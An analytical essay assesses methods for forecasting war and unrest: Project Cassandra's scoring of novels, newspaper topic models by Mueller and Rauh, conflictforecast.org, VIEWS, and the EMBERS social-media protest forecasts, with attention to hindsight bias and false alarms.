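The team's first findings were judgements that a ministry could not easily use. In September 2019 Julian Schlicht, a student of politics and Islam, joined to turn them into data. He told Oltermann that a cultural historian will declare one region red and another yellow, but a scientist asks how to tell when yellow turns orange.

The team scored each book from −1 to +3 on nine indicators, for a total between −9 and 27. A higher total means a more "dangerous" book. Oltermann names the indicators, and the descriptions in the table are based on those names and his examples.

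| Indicator | What it records | Whose behaviour it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Thematic reach | How widely the book's subject concerns its society | The author's |
| Censorship of the text | Bans or cuts | The state's |
| Censorship of the author | Bans on other works, pressure to leave the country | The state's |
| Media response | Amount and tone of coverage | Critics' and editors' |
| Scandals around the text | Public rows over the book | The press's and politicians' |
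| Scandals around the author | Public rows over the person | The press's and politicians' |
| Awards for the author | Prizes for a career | Juries', sometimes the state's |
| Awards for the text | Prizes for this book | Juries', sometimes the state's |
| Narrative strategy | Heroes and villains, or several points of view | The author's |

Only two of the nine criteria, thematic reach and narrative strategy, concern what the author wrote, and together they are worth at most 6 of the 27 points. The other seven concern the book's reception. The team rejected word counts because they would miss irony, but its own score depends mostly on facts anyone could collect without reading the book.

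Zoltán Danyi's *The Carcass Remover* (2015), about the Yugoslav wars, got 12 points. Oltermann attributes the low total mainly to the absence of black-and-white heroes and villains. But a book with several perspectives received 0 or −1 for narrative strategy, so the 3 given to the crudest propaganda would have raised Danyi's total only to 15 or 16. Mustapha Benfodil's *Body Writing* (2018), a collage of an Algerian astrophysicist's diaries and scribbles, got 20. At least half of the 8-point difference between the two books must come from the other indicators.

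Benfodil's book would have scored higher if it had made more impact. Mohamed-Chérif Lachichi's thriller *La Faille* (2018), about violent prisons, corrupt courts and a growing protest movement, scored 22 because its author was well known and widely reviewed. The highest score in the database, 25, went to *2084* (2015), a novel about an Islamist dictatorship by Boualem Sansal, whose books had been banned in Algeria since 2006. Three of the nine indicators describe the author rather than the book, so up to 9 points carry over to a notorious writer's next book.

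Two indicators directly record censorship and account for up to 6 points. State prizes and scandals that officials start can also add to the score. The score therefore partly measures how the state behaves. Repression may well be a useful warning sign, but a researcher could count bans directly, for every country, without scoring any novels. Where censorship is constant, scores will also stay high for decades and won't show when violence might start. And if censors stop a manuscript before publication, the team has no book to score.

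A novel from a calm country can also score high. Suppose a satire is published in a stable democracy. Its subject concerns everyone (3 points), nobody bans the book or its author (0 and 0), and every newspaper reviews it (3). A minister complains about it on television (1), the author has a history of minor controversies (1), and both author and book win major prizes (3 and 3). The book mocks everyone, so it gets 0 for narrative strategy. The total is 14, two points more than Danyi's novel about a real war.

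A single total also does not separate two opposite kinds of book. The three high scorers from Algeria all criticise those in power, so they are probably constructive texts in the flyer's terms. A novel that stirred up hatred of a minority and won a state prize could get the same total, but it would call for a very different response from a diplomat.

Rogge and his colleagues acknowledged that they could not settle whether to count foreign reviews, or whether a book with 24 points was really twice as dangerous as one with 12. They also wondered what they could learn about the politics of Algiers, as opposed to Oran, from a dystopia set in a parallel universe. Rogge's remedy was to score many books so that the errors would average out. That works for random errors, but a bias towards famous or censored authors would remain however many books the team added.

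### Four cases, and when the team read them

The team studied the Kosovo war after it had happened. In 2018 Wertheimer told the ministry that literature had "paved the way for war" at least a decade before the fighting started in 1998. He pointed to a scandal over *Dove Hole*, a 1983 play by Jovan Radulović about a massacre of Serbs by the Ustashe, the Croatian fascists of the Second World War. In 1986 the Serbian Writers' Association expelled its non-Serbian members. Stories of friendship or love between Albanians and Serbs then disappeared, and revisionist historical novels multiplied. According to Wikipedia's article *Project Cassandra (literature)*, the team looked at anti-nationalist writers such as Aleksandar Tišma as well as nationalists such as Vuk Drašković.

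The missing love stories are the most interesting of these signs. Carlo Masala, a professor of international politics who oversaw the ministry's own data-driven forecasting, at first thought the whole idea was crazy, but then remembered that marriages between faiths had become rarer in Bosnia before the war there. A bibliographer could easily check the claim by counting novels with mixed couples for each year from 1970, but Oltermann reports no such count.

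The dates fit Kosovo less well. A forecaster who saw the expulsions of 1986 and allowed five to seven years would have expected violence between 1991 and 1993. That was right for Croatia and Bosnia, where war began in 1991 and 1992, but five years too early for Kosovo. The play about Croatian fascists is also more relevant to relations between Serbs and Croats than to those between Serbs and Albanians. Wertheimer's material may be better evidence about the break-up of Yugoslavia than about the Kosovo war, which he was asked to explain.

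The Boko Haram analysis was also done in hindsight, since the group's uprising began in 2009. The Global Ethic Institute gives 2009 to 2019 as the period of its model analysis, and the same years for a second Nigerian study, on the Biafra conflict in the south-east. If the books also date from those years, the Boko Haram analysis starts when the uprising did and can't show any lead time. Oltermann names no Nigerian novel that would have given a warning.

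**Algeria.** The team picked out Algeria as a region of interest two years before mass protests began in February 2019 and forced President Abdelaziz Bouteflika to resign. Observers broadly classified the country as stable when the team chose it, so the choice deserves some credit. The scores deserve less, because Schlicht, who worked out how to convert the readings into data points, joined seven months after the protests started, and two of the three high-scoring novels date only from 2018.

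The protests were also largely peaceful, and by the definitions conflict forecasters use, they were not an onset of violence, let alone a war. The top-scoring novel is about a religious dictatorship, which is quite different from a crowd demanding democracy. Wertheimer now argues that the pandemic only suspended the movement and that revolutionary forces could still break out "at a suitable moment". He gives no date, so continued peace could not prove him wrong.

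Azerbaijan is the one case in which the team clearly issued a warning before a war. In late 2019, Wertheimer reported to the ministry that Azerbaijan's culture ministry had supplied libraries in Georgia with anti-Armenian books, including works by the poet Khalil Rza Uluturk. He took this as a sign that Azerbaijan was stepping up its propaganda. About a year later, Azerbaijan and Armenia fought for six weeks over Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated enclave in Azerbaijan, and 6,000 people died.

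Wertheimer noticed a real signal, and few ministries would have been watching Georgian libraries. But the signal was a government's shipment of books rather than a novelist's insight, and it came one year before the war, not five. The two countries had already fought over the same territory in the 1990s and in April 2016, so any model that relied on past violence would have ranked the area as high risk. According to Oltermann, the report warned of growing propaganda but did not forecast a war by a given date.

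In slides for an October 2024 talk, Wertheimer added an earlier sign for the Global Ethic Institute's project. In 2012 Akram Aylisli published *Stone Dreams*, a novel that dealt with Azerbaijani pogroms against Armenians, and went overnight from celebrated national writer to enemy of the state. This would have been a better warning, at least seven years before the war, if anyone on the team had recorded it then.

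### The ministry's comparison and the end of the funding

When Wertheimer applied for more money, he was competing with the Fraunhofer Institute in Berlin, part of a large German applied research organisation. The ministry had asked it to run the same pilot with a data-led approach. An anonymous ministry official told Oltermann that Cassandra was simply better. The official said the ministry's own systems could already predict a conflict 12 to 18 months ahead, while Cassandra "promised to register disturbances five to seven years in advance".

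The longer lead time was only promised. Both teams were working on conflicts whose outcome they knew, and it is easy to show a longer lead time by searching backwards from a war for its first sign. The Global Ethic Institute itself claims only three to five years. Neither figure comes with a hit rate, and the official seems to have preferred the method at least partly for what it might one day do.

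The ministry extended the funding by two years and asked for "emotional maps" of crisis regions, especially in Africa and the Middle East. Wertheimer delivered his findings in the summer of 2020, and they met the ministry's formal requirements. The project had spent almost £34,000 less than its budget because trips and seminars were cancelled due to the pandemic. The team was expecting a meeting with the military's Operations Command when Wertheimer learned by phone that the project would end that winter.

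The ministry has not said why it dropped the project. Some people blamed the cost of the pandemic, and others the regular rotation of posts, which had sent one of the project's strongest supporters to Moscow. One official suspected that Cassandra might have made the much more expensive data programmes look bad. Nobody in Oltermann's account blames failed forecasts, but the ministry had no scored forecasts, so nobody could have known whether they had failed.

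### Smaller commissions since 2020

Cassandra has continued on a smaller scale. The German interior ministry commissioned a study of the lasting wounds of reunification. Wikipedia's article lists further work for the Bertelsmann Foundation, a German think tank, and for the federal commissioner for eastern Germany. It also lists a project on Taiwan and China for the NATO Defense College in Rome, and studies of Jordan and Poland from January 2025. The Global Ethic Institute says its team is now analysing Kosovo, the Caucasus and the Sahel.

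The first issue of the project's newsletter, from the beginning of 2022, is a rare record of the project's interests before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Global Ethic Institute's project site lists its topics as the protest culture in Poland, the situation on the Polish–Belarusian border, appeals by artists and recent books. An invasion was not among the listed topics, although Wertheimer had told Oltermann in 2021 that he wanted to study tensions in Ukraine. The second issue collected "Cassandra voices" on Russia's war against Ukraine.

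*Cassandra Projekt* (2025) proposes an AI system, modeled on Wertheimer's use of literature, that would follow cultural trends and online narratives to anticipate deepfakes.

### False alarms

How much a high score means depends on how often high-scoring books appear where no war follows. Oltermann reports no comparison countries, and every case the project has published concerns a place that had already seen violence or that the team already thought was at risk. The method's false alarm rate is therefore unknown. A fair test would need to include peaceful countries as well.

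One of Wertheimer's slides quotes a question from a German newspaper about why the EU didn't know what Tom Clancy knew. Clancy, an American thriller writer, had imagined a Russian leader who sets out to retake Crimea and destabilise Ukraine. But he also wrote *Debt of Honor*, in which Japan goes to war with the United States, and *The Bear and the Dragon*, in which China invades Siberia. Treating his novels as forecasts would have given a correct warning about Ukraine and false warnings about the other two wars.

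Hindsight also affects the project's other readings. In her report *Cassandra*, team member Wolting (2022) discusses Linus Reichlin's *Das Leuchten in der Ferne*, a 2013 novel about a German journalist whom militants take hostage in Afghanistan. She concludes from it that Western laws would lose their force there once the foreign troops left, but the journal received her report on 30 September 2021, six weeks after the Taliban took Kabul. Wolting also says the first case studies show that literary texts point to key themes earlier than other media do. This claim matters most to a ministry, but she doesn't support it with a comparison to newspapers.

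The selection of the 300 books raises a similar difficulty, because the team chose them with the help of writers and critics in regions it was already worried about. Oltermann describes no rule for which books to include, and advisers who know the project is looking for signs of conflict will tend to recommend novels about conflict. He also reports no check on whether two people would give the same book the same score, a test Winter's coders had to pass before they could start. Wertheimer's 2024 essay lists different criteria from the nine, including the construction of enemy images, mythologising and symbolic violence, so an outsider could not easily repeat the scoring.

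Martin Billheimer, in CounterPunch's *Cassandra and Her Complex*, objected in 2021 that such readers will find in novels only what they are looking for. He also complained that a literary explanation of Boko Haram leaves out corruption, covert funding and the economic policies imposed by foreign lenders. He is scornful, but his first point is hard to answer unless the team wrote down its forecasts in advance. The second is less damaging, because a warning sign needn't be a cause. Still, officials who mistake it for a cause may spend money on counter-narratives when they should be tackling corruption.

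Rusty Guinn, who works in investment research, is a friendlier critic. In Epsilon Theory's *Let Me Make the Songs*, he thinks that some moods show up only in the arts, but he would rather measure an idea's influence by how far its language spreads through news, blogs and press releases than by the acclaim of the book it came from. Repeated phrases show that people beyond a prize jury have taken up a novel's ideas.

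The first of Wertheimer's two main replies to such doubts is that literature is not clairvoyance, and that the project explores possibilities and doesn't predict particular escalations at particular times and places. That reasonably describes what a novel can offer, and on that basis nobody should score it like a weather forecast. Yet in the same essay he writes that a glance at the project's "Conflict and Emotion Map" can show whether a violent national revolution is imminent or the coming demonstrations will fizzle out, and whether to prepare an evacuation. Those are predictions, and an army that acted on them would need to know how often they are right.

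His second and more persuasive reply is that the method should complement quantitative forecasting, not replace it. Officials also valued the network of writers, who shared their knowledge free of charge and could help draft counter-narratives. A defence ministry could benefit from talking to Algerian and Nigerian novelists even if the book scores were worthless. The Global Ethic Institute's current work in the Caucasus and the Sahel gives it a chance to find out whether the scores add anything to a forecast that already uses news and past violence. Neither Wertheimer's essay nor the Institute's pages give a forecast for either region with a date and a probability.

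## Forecasting conflict from newspaper text

Newspapers cover nearly every country, at peace or at war, and their archives go back decades. Researchers can therefore compare the news that came before wars with the news from years when no war broke out, which Project Cassandra never did. Mueller and Rauh have taken this approach furthest. Earlier researchers counted alarming words or measured the tone of coverage.

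### Counting words and measuring tone

In 2014, Thomas Chadefaux published the best-known count of conflict-related words in the news, covering more than 60 million pages. He reported that the counts gave useful warning more than a year before wars between states and about six months before civil wars. But fixing the word list in advance means guessing how the next war will be described and ignoring every article that isn't about conflict.

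Kalev Leetaru's *Culturomics 2.0* (2011) measured the tone of thirty years of world news by comparing positive and negative words. He found that coverage of Egypt turned unusually negative in January 2011, just before protesters forced out President Hosni Mubarak. It had been that negative only twice before, in January 1991, when American aircraft were bombing Iraqi forces in Kuwait, and in March 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq. Mubarak stayed in power both times, so the signal would have wrongly predicted his fall in two of three cases. The protests also began on 25 January, so part of that month's tone reflected the uprising itself. Leetaru's article appeared in September, months after Mubarak fell.

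Ben Hunt had a different explanation for why news might predict war. He finished a doctorate on the subject in 1991 and published *Getting to War* in 1997. According to Epsilon Theory, where he is Rusty Guinn's partner, Hunt studied news both as a predictor of war and as a tool that institutions and individuals use to persuade the public that war is necessary. If Hunt is right, an analyst should read newspapers from the country that may attack, including those its government controls, whereas reporters in any country could notice rising tension.

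### How a topic model works

Mueller and Rauh wanted to use the whole text without deciding beforehand which words matter. They used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a topic model that the computer scientists David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan introduced in 2003. It treats each article as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of probabilities over words. The probability that a word drawn from an article is, say, "army" is then

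P(word | article) = Σₖ P(word | topic k) × P(topic k | article)

where the sum runs over all the topics. Suppose there are only two topics and five words:

| Word | Conflict topic | Justice topic |
|---|---|---|
| army | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| attack | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| court | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| judge | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| capital | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A report on the trial of an army officer might be 30 per cent conflict and 70 per cent justice. The probability of "army" is then 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.155, and the probability of "court" is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.295. "Capital" has a probability of 0.10 for any mixture of the two topics, so it doesn't help identify what the article is about.

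The computer infers both the topics and the mixtures from the articles alone. It first assigns every word in every article to a topic at random. Then it repeatedly goes through the words and reassigns each one by chance. A topic is more likely to get the word if it already accounts for much of the article and already contains the same word from other articles. Words that often appear together gradually collect in the same topic. The researcher chooses the number of topics but not their content, and names them afterwards based on their most probable words.

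Mueller and Rauh describe a country's news in a given year by averaging the topic mixtures of all its articles, weighted by length. They also add the equivalent of 50 words spread evenly over all the topics, so that a few short articles don't influence the model too much. This hardly affects a country with thousands of articles, but if a country's only article in a year is 50 words long, its topic shares end up halfway between that article's and an even mixture.

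Topics can also adapt to changes in vocabulary. When Mueller and Rauh estimated them on articles up to 1995, the top words of one conflict topic included "Serb", "Gulf" and "United Nations". With articles up to 2015, "terrorist", "insurgent", "Shiite" and "Sunni" had replaced these, while words such as "attack", "army" and "soldier" stayed. Someone using a fixed word list would have had to notice the change and edit the list by hand.

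### Predicting when, as well as where

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mueller and Rauh, 2018) uses about 700,000 articles on 185 countries, published between 1975 and 2015 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Economist*. After the usual cleaning, the articles contained about 900,000 different words and short phrases, which a topic model reduced to 15 topic shares for each country and year.

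Forecasters can look accurate just by knowing which countries are dangerous. For example, democracies have fewer civil wars than other countries, so a simple model assigns them less risk. But within a single country, the standard democracy score tends to be higher just before a war, so the same model would show the country getting safer as war approached. The Fund for Peace's fragility index similarly showed Syria, Libya and Egypt becoming less fragile right up to the upheavals of 2011.

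Mueller and Rauh dealt with this by separating the two kinds of difference. Their regression is

onsetᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = α + βᵢ + θᵢₜ · β_topics + error

Here onsetᵢ,ₜ₊₁ is 1 if conflict breaks out in country i next year and 0 if it doesn't, and θᵢₜ is the list of this year's topic shares. The country effect βᵢ captures whatever makes country i more or less dangerous in every year, such as mountains, poverty or a history of war. The overall forecast uses the whole equation, while the within forecast drops βᵢ and so relies only on changes in the country's news.

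Suppose country A has had several wars and has a country effect of 0.10, while country B has had none and has an effect of 0. This year A's news is calm and adds 0.01, while B's is alarming and adds 0.06. The overall forecast includes the country effect, so A ranks as riskier, with 0.11 against B's 0.06. The within forecast leaves it out, so B ranks first, with 0.06 against A's 0.01. Without the within forecast, a ministry might miss the danger in B.

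To avoid using hindsight, they estimated the topics and the regression for each year from 1995 to 2013 using only the data available by then, and forecast the following year. They scored the forecasts by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which conflict broke out received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They did the same for five models from earlier research and for a model that used only the country effects. The table gives the AUCs for armed conflict, which requires 25 battle deaths in a year, and for the deadlier category of civil war.

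| Model | Civil war, overall | Civil war, within | Armed conflict, overall | Armed conflict, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper topics | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Rainfall in Africa | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Aid and income shocks | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Economic and political variables | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Event data with economic and political variables | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
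| Conflict word counts with conflict history and institutions | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Country effects only | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

In the last row, a forecast based only on where wars had happened before was about as accurate as most of the published models. Without the country effects, those models lost much, and sometimes all, of their accuracy, while the topic model lost little.

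A model using word counts, based on Chadefaux's work, did worse than chance at predicting the timing of civil wars, partly because it also included political and historical variables. When Mueller and Rauh used the counts without those variables, the counts did help to predict when civil wars would start, though adding topics still improved the predictions.

The within model forecast better than the overall model in countries with no earlier onset in the data, with an AUC of 0.83 against 0.76 for civil war and 0.70 against 0.61 for armed conflict. At the end of 2010, the overall model's top candidates for civil war were Chad, Sri Lanka, Uganda, Colombia and the Philippines, all of which had seen several recent outbreaks. The within model's top candidates were Yemen and four countries with no previous onset. It also ranked Libya and Syria much higher than the overall model did.

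Even a model that ranks risk well produces many false alarms when the event is rare. Only about one in ten of the within model's warnings came true.

### What newspapers stop covering

Mueller and Rauh then used an algorithm to pick the most useful predictors from the 15 topics and some thirty other variables, including conflict word counts, event counts and child mortality. The algorithm penalises each additional variable, so it keeps only those that improve the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. They ran it at three levels of strictness for each of the two kinds of conflict. The only variable selected in all six runs was the share of news about courts and the law.

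The share of newspaper text about the courts falls significantly in the year before a conflict and rises again after the conflict ends. The fall remains when the regression controls for all the other topics, so it isn't simply a result of war reporting taking up more of the paper. Forecasts of civil war that left out the conflict topics were almost as good as those that included them, with a within-country AUC of 0.79 instead of 0.82.

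Perhaps the courts themselves help prevent conflict. Other research suggests that checks on those in power do, and Mueller and Rauh note that their result fits this research. But judges may instead be working as before while editors move their few correspondents from the courts to a political crisis. The forecast would work equally well either way, though a donor deciding whether to pay for judges' training would need to know which explanation is true.

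### The hard problem

By 2021 Mueller and Rauh had more than 4 million articles, enough to forecast month by month, and they turned to countries that had been quiet for ten years. They replaced the regression with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the last death was more than two years ago. One of their simplified trees first splits cases by how much recent news concerned international relations. Conflict broke out in the following month in 4.1 per cent of the cases with little such news and in 1.9 per cent of the others.

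Questions about past violence tend to come near the top of the trees, and questions about news topics further down. In effect, the forest relies on the news mainly when a country's history is of little help in predicting conflict.

The history model used only the number of months since the last death, the last month with at least 50 deaths, and the last month with at least 500. Across all countries, it had an AUC of 0.92 with or without 30 news topics added. In countries that had been quiet for ten years, history alone scored 0.53, barely better than guessing, while text scored 0.79 both alone and with history. The news therefore helped most in the rare cases that matter for prevention. These cases are few, and the 95 per cent interval around the 0.79 runs from 0.72 to 0.86.

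The gap between 0.53 and 0.79 probably overstates how well the news predicts *when* conflict will start. The history model is a weak baseline because it has almost no information to use after ten quiet years. Some of the 30 topics are also about particular regions, including the Middle East, Russia, South America and China. The forest can use these to infer where a country is, and some regions are more dangerous than others. The 2018 paper's country effects guarded against this, but the forest has none. The earlier within scores of 0.83 and 0.70 for previously peaceful countries are therefore better evidence that changes in the news help predict conflict, though they come from yearly forecasts and a much smaller corpus.

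The topics that stand out before these outbreaks differ somewhat from those before other outbreaks. Terrorism takes up almost twice its usual share of the news. Religion's share is also higher than in peaceful months, but only slightly so before outbreaks in countries with recent violence.

Mueller and Rauh also asked how high a risk must be before someone should act. Suppose a war costs D, an attempt to prevent it costs I, and the attempt works with probability p. Intervening is then worthwhile when

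risk × p × D > I

They assumed that a war costs $100 billion, an intervention costs $1 billion a month, and one intervention in four succeeds. Intervening then breaks even when the risk of war is 1 ÷ (0.25 × 100), or 4 per cent. If only one in twenty succeeds, the break-even risk is 20 per cent. When they applied a fuller version of this calculation to their past forecasts, the best thresholds were 4.7 per cent and about 20 per cent.

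At the lower threshold, governments would have intervened in about 25 countries every month, and violence would have broken out without intervention in 16 per cent of these cases. These interventions would have cost $300 billion a year, more than rich countries spend on all development aid, so the calculation is more useful as a guide to how the threshold should move than as a plan.

The forecast risk for Lesotho rose sharply during a political crisis in 2014 that included gunfire and an apparent coup attempt, but UCDP recorded no deaths, so this counts as a false alarm. The model missed Belarus, where a death in August 2020 counted as an onset. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the risk stayed above the intervention threshold for a long time before the violence began. Monthly scoring counts most of those early warnings as errors, but they would have suited the slow remedies that development agencies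 offer.

### How conflictforecast.org works now

The public site uses the same method with 15 topics instead of 30. Each month it downloads the latest articles, re-estimates the topics and updates the forecasts for more than 170 countries. According to Conflict Forecast, the project's description of itself, no one on the team adjusts the results. The team accepts that the site will therefore make some mistakes that a country expert would not.

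For each country, the site forecasts whether there will be any violence, whether there will be armed conflict and how many people will die, over the next three months and the next twelve. It publishes two versions of each forecast. The text model uses only news, and its forecasts come out in the first week of the month. The "best" model also uses the history of violence, so its forecasts come out after UCDP releases its new figures around the 20th. A newer set of forecasts covers about 65,000 squares of land, each about 55 kilometres across. When Mueller and colleagues described this set in 2024, they could check only three months of its live forecasts.

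Their test of the national forecasts covers January 2010 to August 2022. When the alarm was set to catch half of all onsets of armed conflict within twelve months, more than 80 per cent of the best model's warnings were right. For countries that had been peaceful for five years, only about 20 per cent of warnings were right when the alarm caught a fifth of the onsets. To catch 20 out of 100 such outbreaks, a ministry would have to follow up about 100 warnings, 80 of them false.

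The text model was sometimes more precise than the combined one for the very highest warnings in these countries, because a long peace makes the combined model slow to react. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend also checking the text model for surprises. Accuracy held up through the Arab Spring and the pandemic, which both changed what newspapers wrote about. None of these forecasts covers an invasion of one country by another.

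### News against past violence alone

Another forecasting project, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), is run by researchers at Uppsala University and combines many models into forecasts up to three years ahead. VIEWS has also organised two competitions for outside teams. The first, whose results appeared in 2022, asked teams to forecast rises and falls in violence in Africa. Conflict Forecast reports that its approach "performed extremely well". In a separate article, Mueller and Rauh explained that their model relied largely on past violence, and that news contributed mainly to forecasts of rare outbreaks in peaceful countries. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) reports that the organisers' main conclusion was that more flexible models tend to do better.

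Competitions like these are a poor test of whether news text improves forecasts. Each team's model uses its own data and algorithm, so a high rank may have little to do with the articles.

*Beyond Closed Doors* (Zakotianskyi 2025), a master's thesis in computer science, comes closer to comparing forecasts with and without the news. Zakotianskyi trained a model on UCDP's record of past violence, then fed its forecasts into a second model together with conflictforecast.org's news topics. For all onsets from 2018 to 2023, the topics improved the score by 1 to 2 per cent. His best forecast gave the model with news only a quarter of the weight and the model with history alone the rest.

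His results partly conflict with Mueller and Rauh's. His model with news was less reliable on outbreaks after five quiet years, while one based on history alone did well on them. The public news topics start in 2010, so the model with news had few years to learn from, and such outbreaks are so rare that a handful can change the result. Still, the difference suggests that the large gain from text in hard cases depends on the set-up.

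Zakotianskyi also tried to keep more of the information in the text. He had a neural network turn each of about 20,000 monthly summaries from CrisisWatch, a conflict-monitoring bulletin, into a list of numbers instead of 15 topic shares. The forecasts didn't improve significantly, and he thought 20,000 examples were too few for such a model. He is more hopeful about work by Croicu and von der Maase, who use individual news articles to forecast whether fighting between particular pairs of opponents will grow or fade. He says their model captures short-term changes better than traditional country-level models.

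In countries where people are already fighting, news mainly makes forecasts more likely to predict a change in violence. Mueller and colleagues sorted some 24,000 monthly cases by whether violence rose, fell or stayed at about the same level over the next three months. The text model correctly identified 82 per cent of the rises and 19 per cent of the falls, compared with 71 and 7 per cent for the best other model. But it was right in only 52 per cent of the cases where violence stayed at about the same level, compared with 87 per cent for the other model. Because those cases make up nine tenths of the total, the text model correctly predicted about 290 more changes but wrongly predicted a change in about 7,500 more cases.

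Recent work has also raised the standard that text has to meet. Schincariol's model uses only past deaths. It takes the pattern of deaths in an area over the past year, finds the most similar patterns in records since 1989, and bases its forecast on what followed them. In Africa and the Middle East it was more accurate than VIEWS's combined model, which uses many variables. On the border between Kenya and Somalia, for example, VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares during the first half of 2023. Schincariol's model forecast this in 8 squares, and it happened in 7.

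In *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) forecast deaths up to a year ahead from VIEWS data. They found that recent violence and its spread from neighbouring areas contributed most to the forecasts, while slow-moving factors added little. The VIEWS data that Zakotianskyi used have 126 variables and no news topics, so these results show how hard it is to outperform forecasts based on past violence, but not whether news would improve them.

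### Countries with few reporters

In Mueller and Rauh's 2018 corpus, a country had about 120 articles a year on average, but the number ranged from one to more than 5,500. Large, rich and democratic countries got more coverage. Countries also got almost 70 extra articles in the year before a conflict and about 100 extra in a year of conflict. English-language coverage of wars is just as uneven, for example between Myanmar and Israel. A model trained on article counts might overestimate the risk in countries that get more coverage for other reasons.

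Mueller and Rauh address uneven press coverage in two ways. They use each topic's share of a country's news instead of counting articles, so a country doesn't look dangerous just because newspapers write about it a lot. They also include country effects, which absorb anything constant about how the press treats a place. If American papers always write about Haiti in terms of disaster, Haiti's average already includes this, and only a change in the coverage will move the within-country forecast.

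To check whether gaps in reporting explain both the warnings and the record of violence, Mueller and Rauh also forecast large refugee movements, which the UN refugee agency counts through its own local staff. The within forecast predicted these too, at least as well as the overall forecast did.

These answers only partly solve the problem. Country effects remove constant differences between countries, but the press often changes in a crisis. When a government expels foreign correspondents or closes a newspaper, the mixture of topics shifts because different people are now writing. Sometimes that shift is a useful warning, but coverage can also drop because a country's one correspondent has moved to a bigger story. For a country with a handful of articles a year, one reporter's interests can determine the topic shares.

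The later random forest also dropped some of this protection. It has no country effects, and it uses the amount of text about each country as a predictor, which turned out to be one of its half-dozen most important. More text may mean that something is happening in a country, or just that editors care about it.

The corpus has improved more clearly. Most of the articles now come from BBC Monitor, which follows and translates local media around the world, so the site depends much less on what three British and American publications print. The local media also give the model some access to the domestic campaigns for war that interested Hunt. Mueller and colleagues added LatinNews because BBC Monitor concentrates on Asia and Africa.

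## Social media, hate speech and the start of violence

In a country with few reporters, social media posts may be the only text written there on the day something happens. Some posts announce plans, such as a gathering outside a ministry on Saturday. Researchers have tried to forecast unrest from these posts. Others have studied whether hostile speech, on the radio or online, leads people to attack others when they otherwise would not have.

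### From a post to an alert

The best-documented forecasting attempt is EMBERS (Early Model Based Event Recognition using Surrogates). Researchers at Virginia Tech and several partners built it for IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. From November 2012 it ran day and night, emailing IARPA forecasts of protests in ten Latin American countries. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes how it turned social media posts into forecasts.

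The software collected tweets, Facebook event pages, news reports and blogs, along with exchange rates and the number of people using Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. It then identified the place each tweet concerned. Only about 5 per cent of tweets carried coordinates, and the people who sent them were probably richer than most because they owned smartphones. For the rest, the software looked for a place the user had tagged, then for one in the user's profile or in the tweet itself. A tweet about Caracas from someone in Miami could therefore count as Venezuelan. The software also converted vague dates into exact ones, so "tomorrow" in a tweet about a union meeting became 15 January 2013.

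Five models then tried to predict protests. The first searched for phrases such as "plan to strike" and kept only messages with a future date in the same sentence and, for tweets, at least 20 retweets. The second counted 614 words and 192 phrases about unrest and combined the daily totals with the economic and other data. The third started from a few words such as "protest" and "march", collected the tweets that contained them, added the words that stood out in those tweets, and repeated this until the list stopped changing. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports that this model picked up Venezuelan protests over a shortage of toilet paper, a term few people would have put on a list of protest words. The fourth tracked how topics spread from users to their followers. The fifth used no posts and assumed that recent patterns of protest would continue.

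EMBERS merged the results and discarded duplicates. Each alert gave a date, a city, the group likely to protest and why, whether the protest would be violent, and a probability. To forecast attacks on a minority, a system would look for hatred and dehumanising words instead of calls to gather, though the other steps would be much the same. EMBERS forecast events for whole cities, but a government with the same data could also follow individual accounts.

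### How well EMBERS did

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that works for the American government, scored the EMBERS forecasts against its analysts' lists of protests reported by leading newspapers in each country. In the third year, EMBERS reached a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79, with an average lead time of 9.76 days. IARPA's targets were 0.80 for both precision and recall, and seven days for lead time.

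These figures are less impressive than they look because the matching rules were lenient. An alert could count as correct if a protest took place anywhere in the same country within seven days of the predicted date. The rules matched alerts to protests one to one, so in a country with frequent protests, precision and recall depended largely on whether there were more alerts or more protests. In the 2014 results, recall was 1.0 in six of the ten countries. For Brazil, precision was 0.45, which means EMBERS had sent more than two alerts for every protest.

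The team also measured lead time to the day a newspaper reported the protest, so an alert sent after the protest but before the report could still count.

The quality score is more informative. It gave a matched alert up to one point each for the date, place, type of protest and group involved, and averaged 3.11 out of 4 in the 2014 results and 3.4 in the third year. The model that read no posts scored 3.0 on its own, and none of the other four models scored higher overall. But the combined system beat a similar simple rule by about 0.4 points, and by a full point when an alert also had to be within 300 kilometres of the protest. The text therefore seems to have helped most in predicting where people would protest.

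A peaceful protest isn't political violence, but the quality score for EMBERS forecasts gives little weight to the difference. Suppose EMBERS forecasts that teachers will march peacefully over pay in Quito on 10 May, but the march takes place on 12 May and the teachers fight the police. The alert loses two sevenths of a point for the date and a third of a point for missing the violence, so it scores 3.38 out of 4, almost exactly the third-year average. In February 2014 EMBERS did correctly forecast that student protests around San Cristóbal in Venezuela would turn violent. But Muthiah and colleagues' sample alert, which forecasts a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February, also mentions three deaths on 12 February, so by then a forecaster only had to expect the violence to continue.

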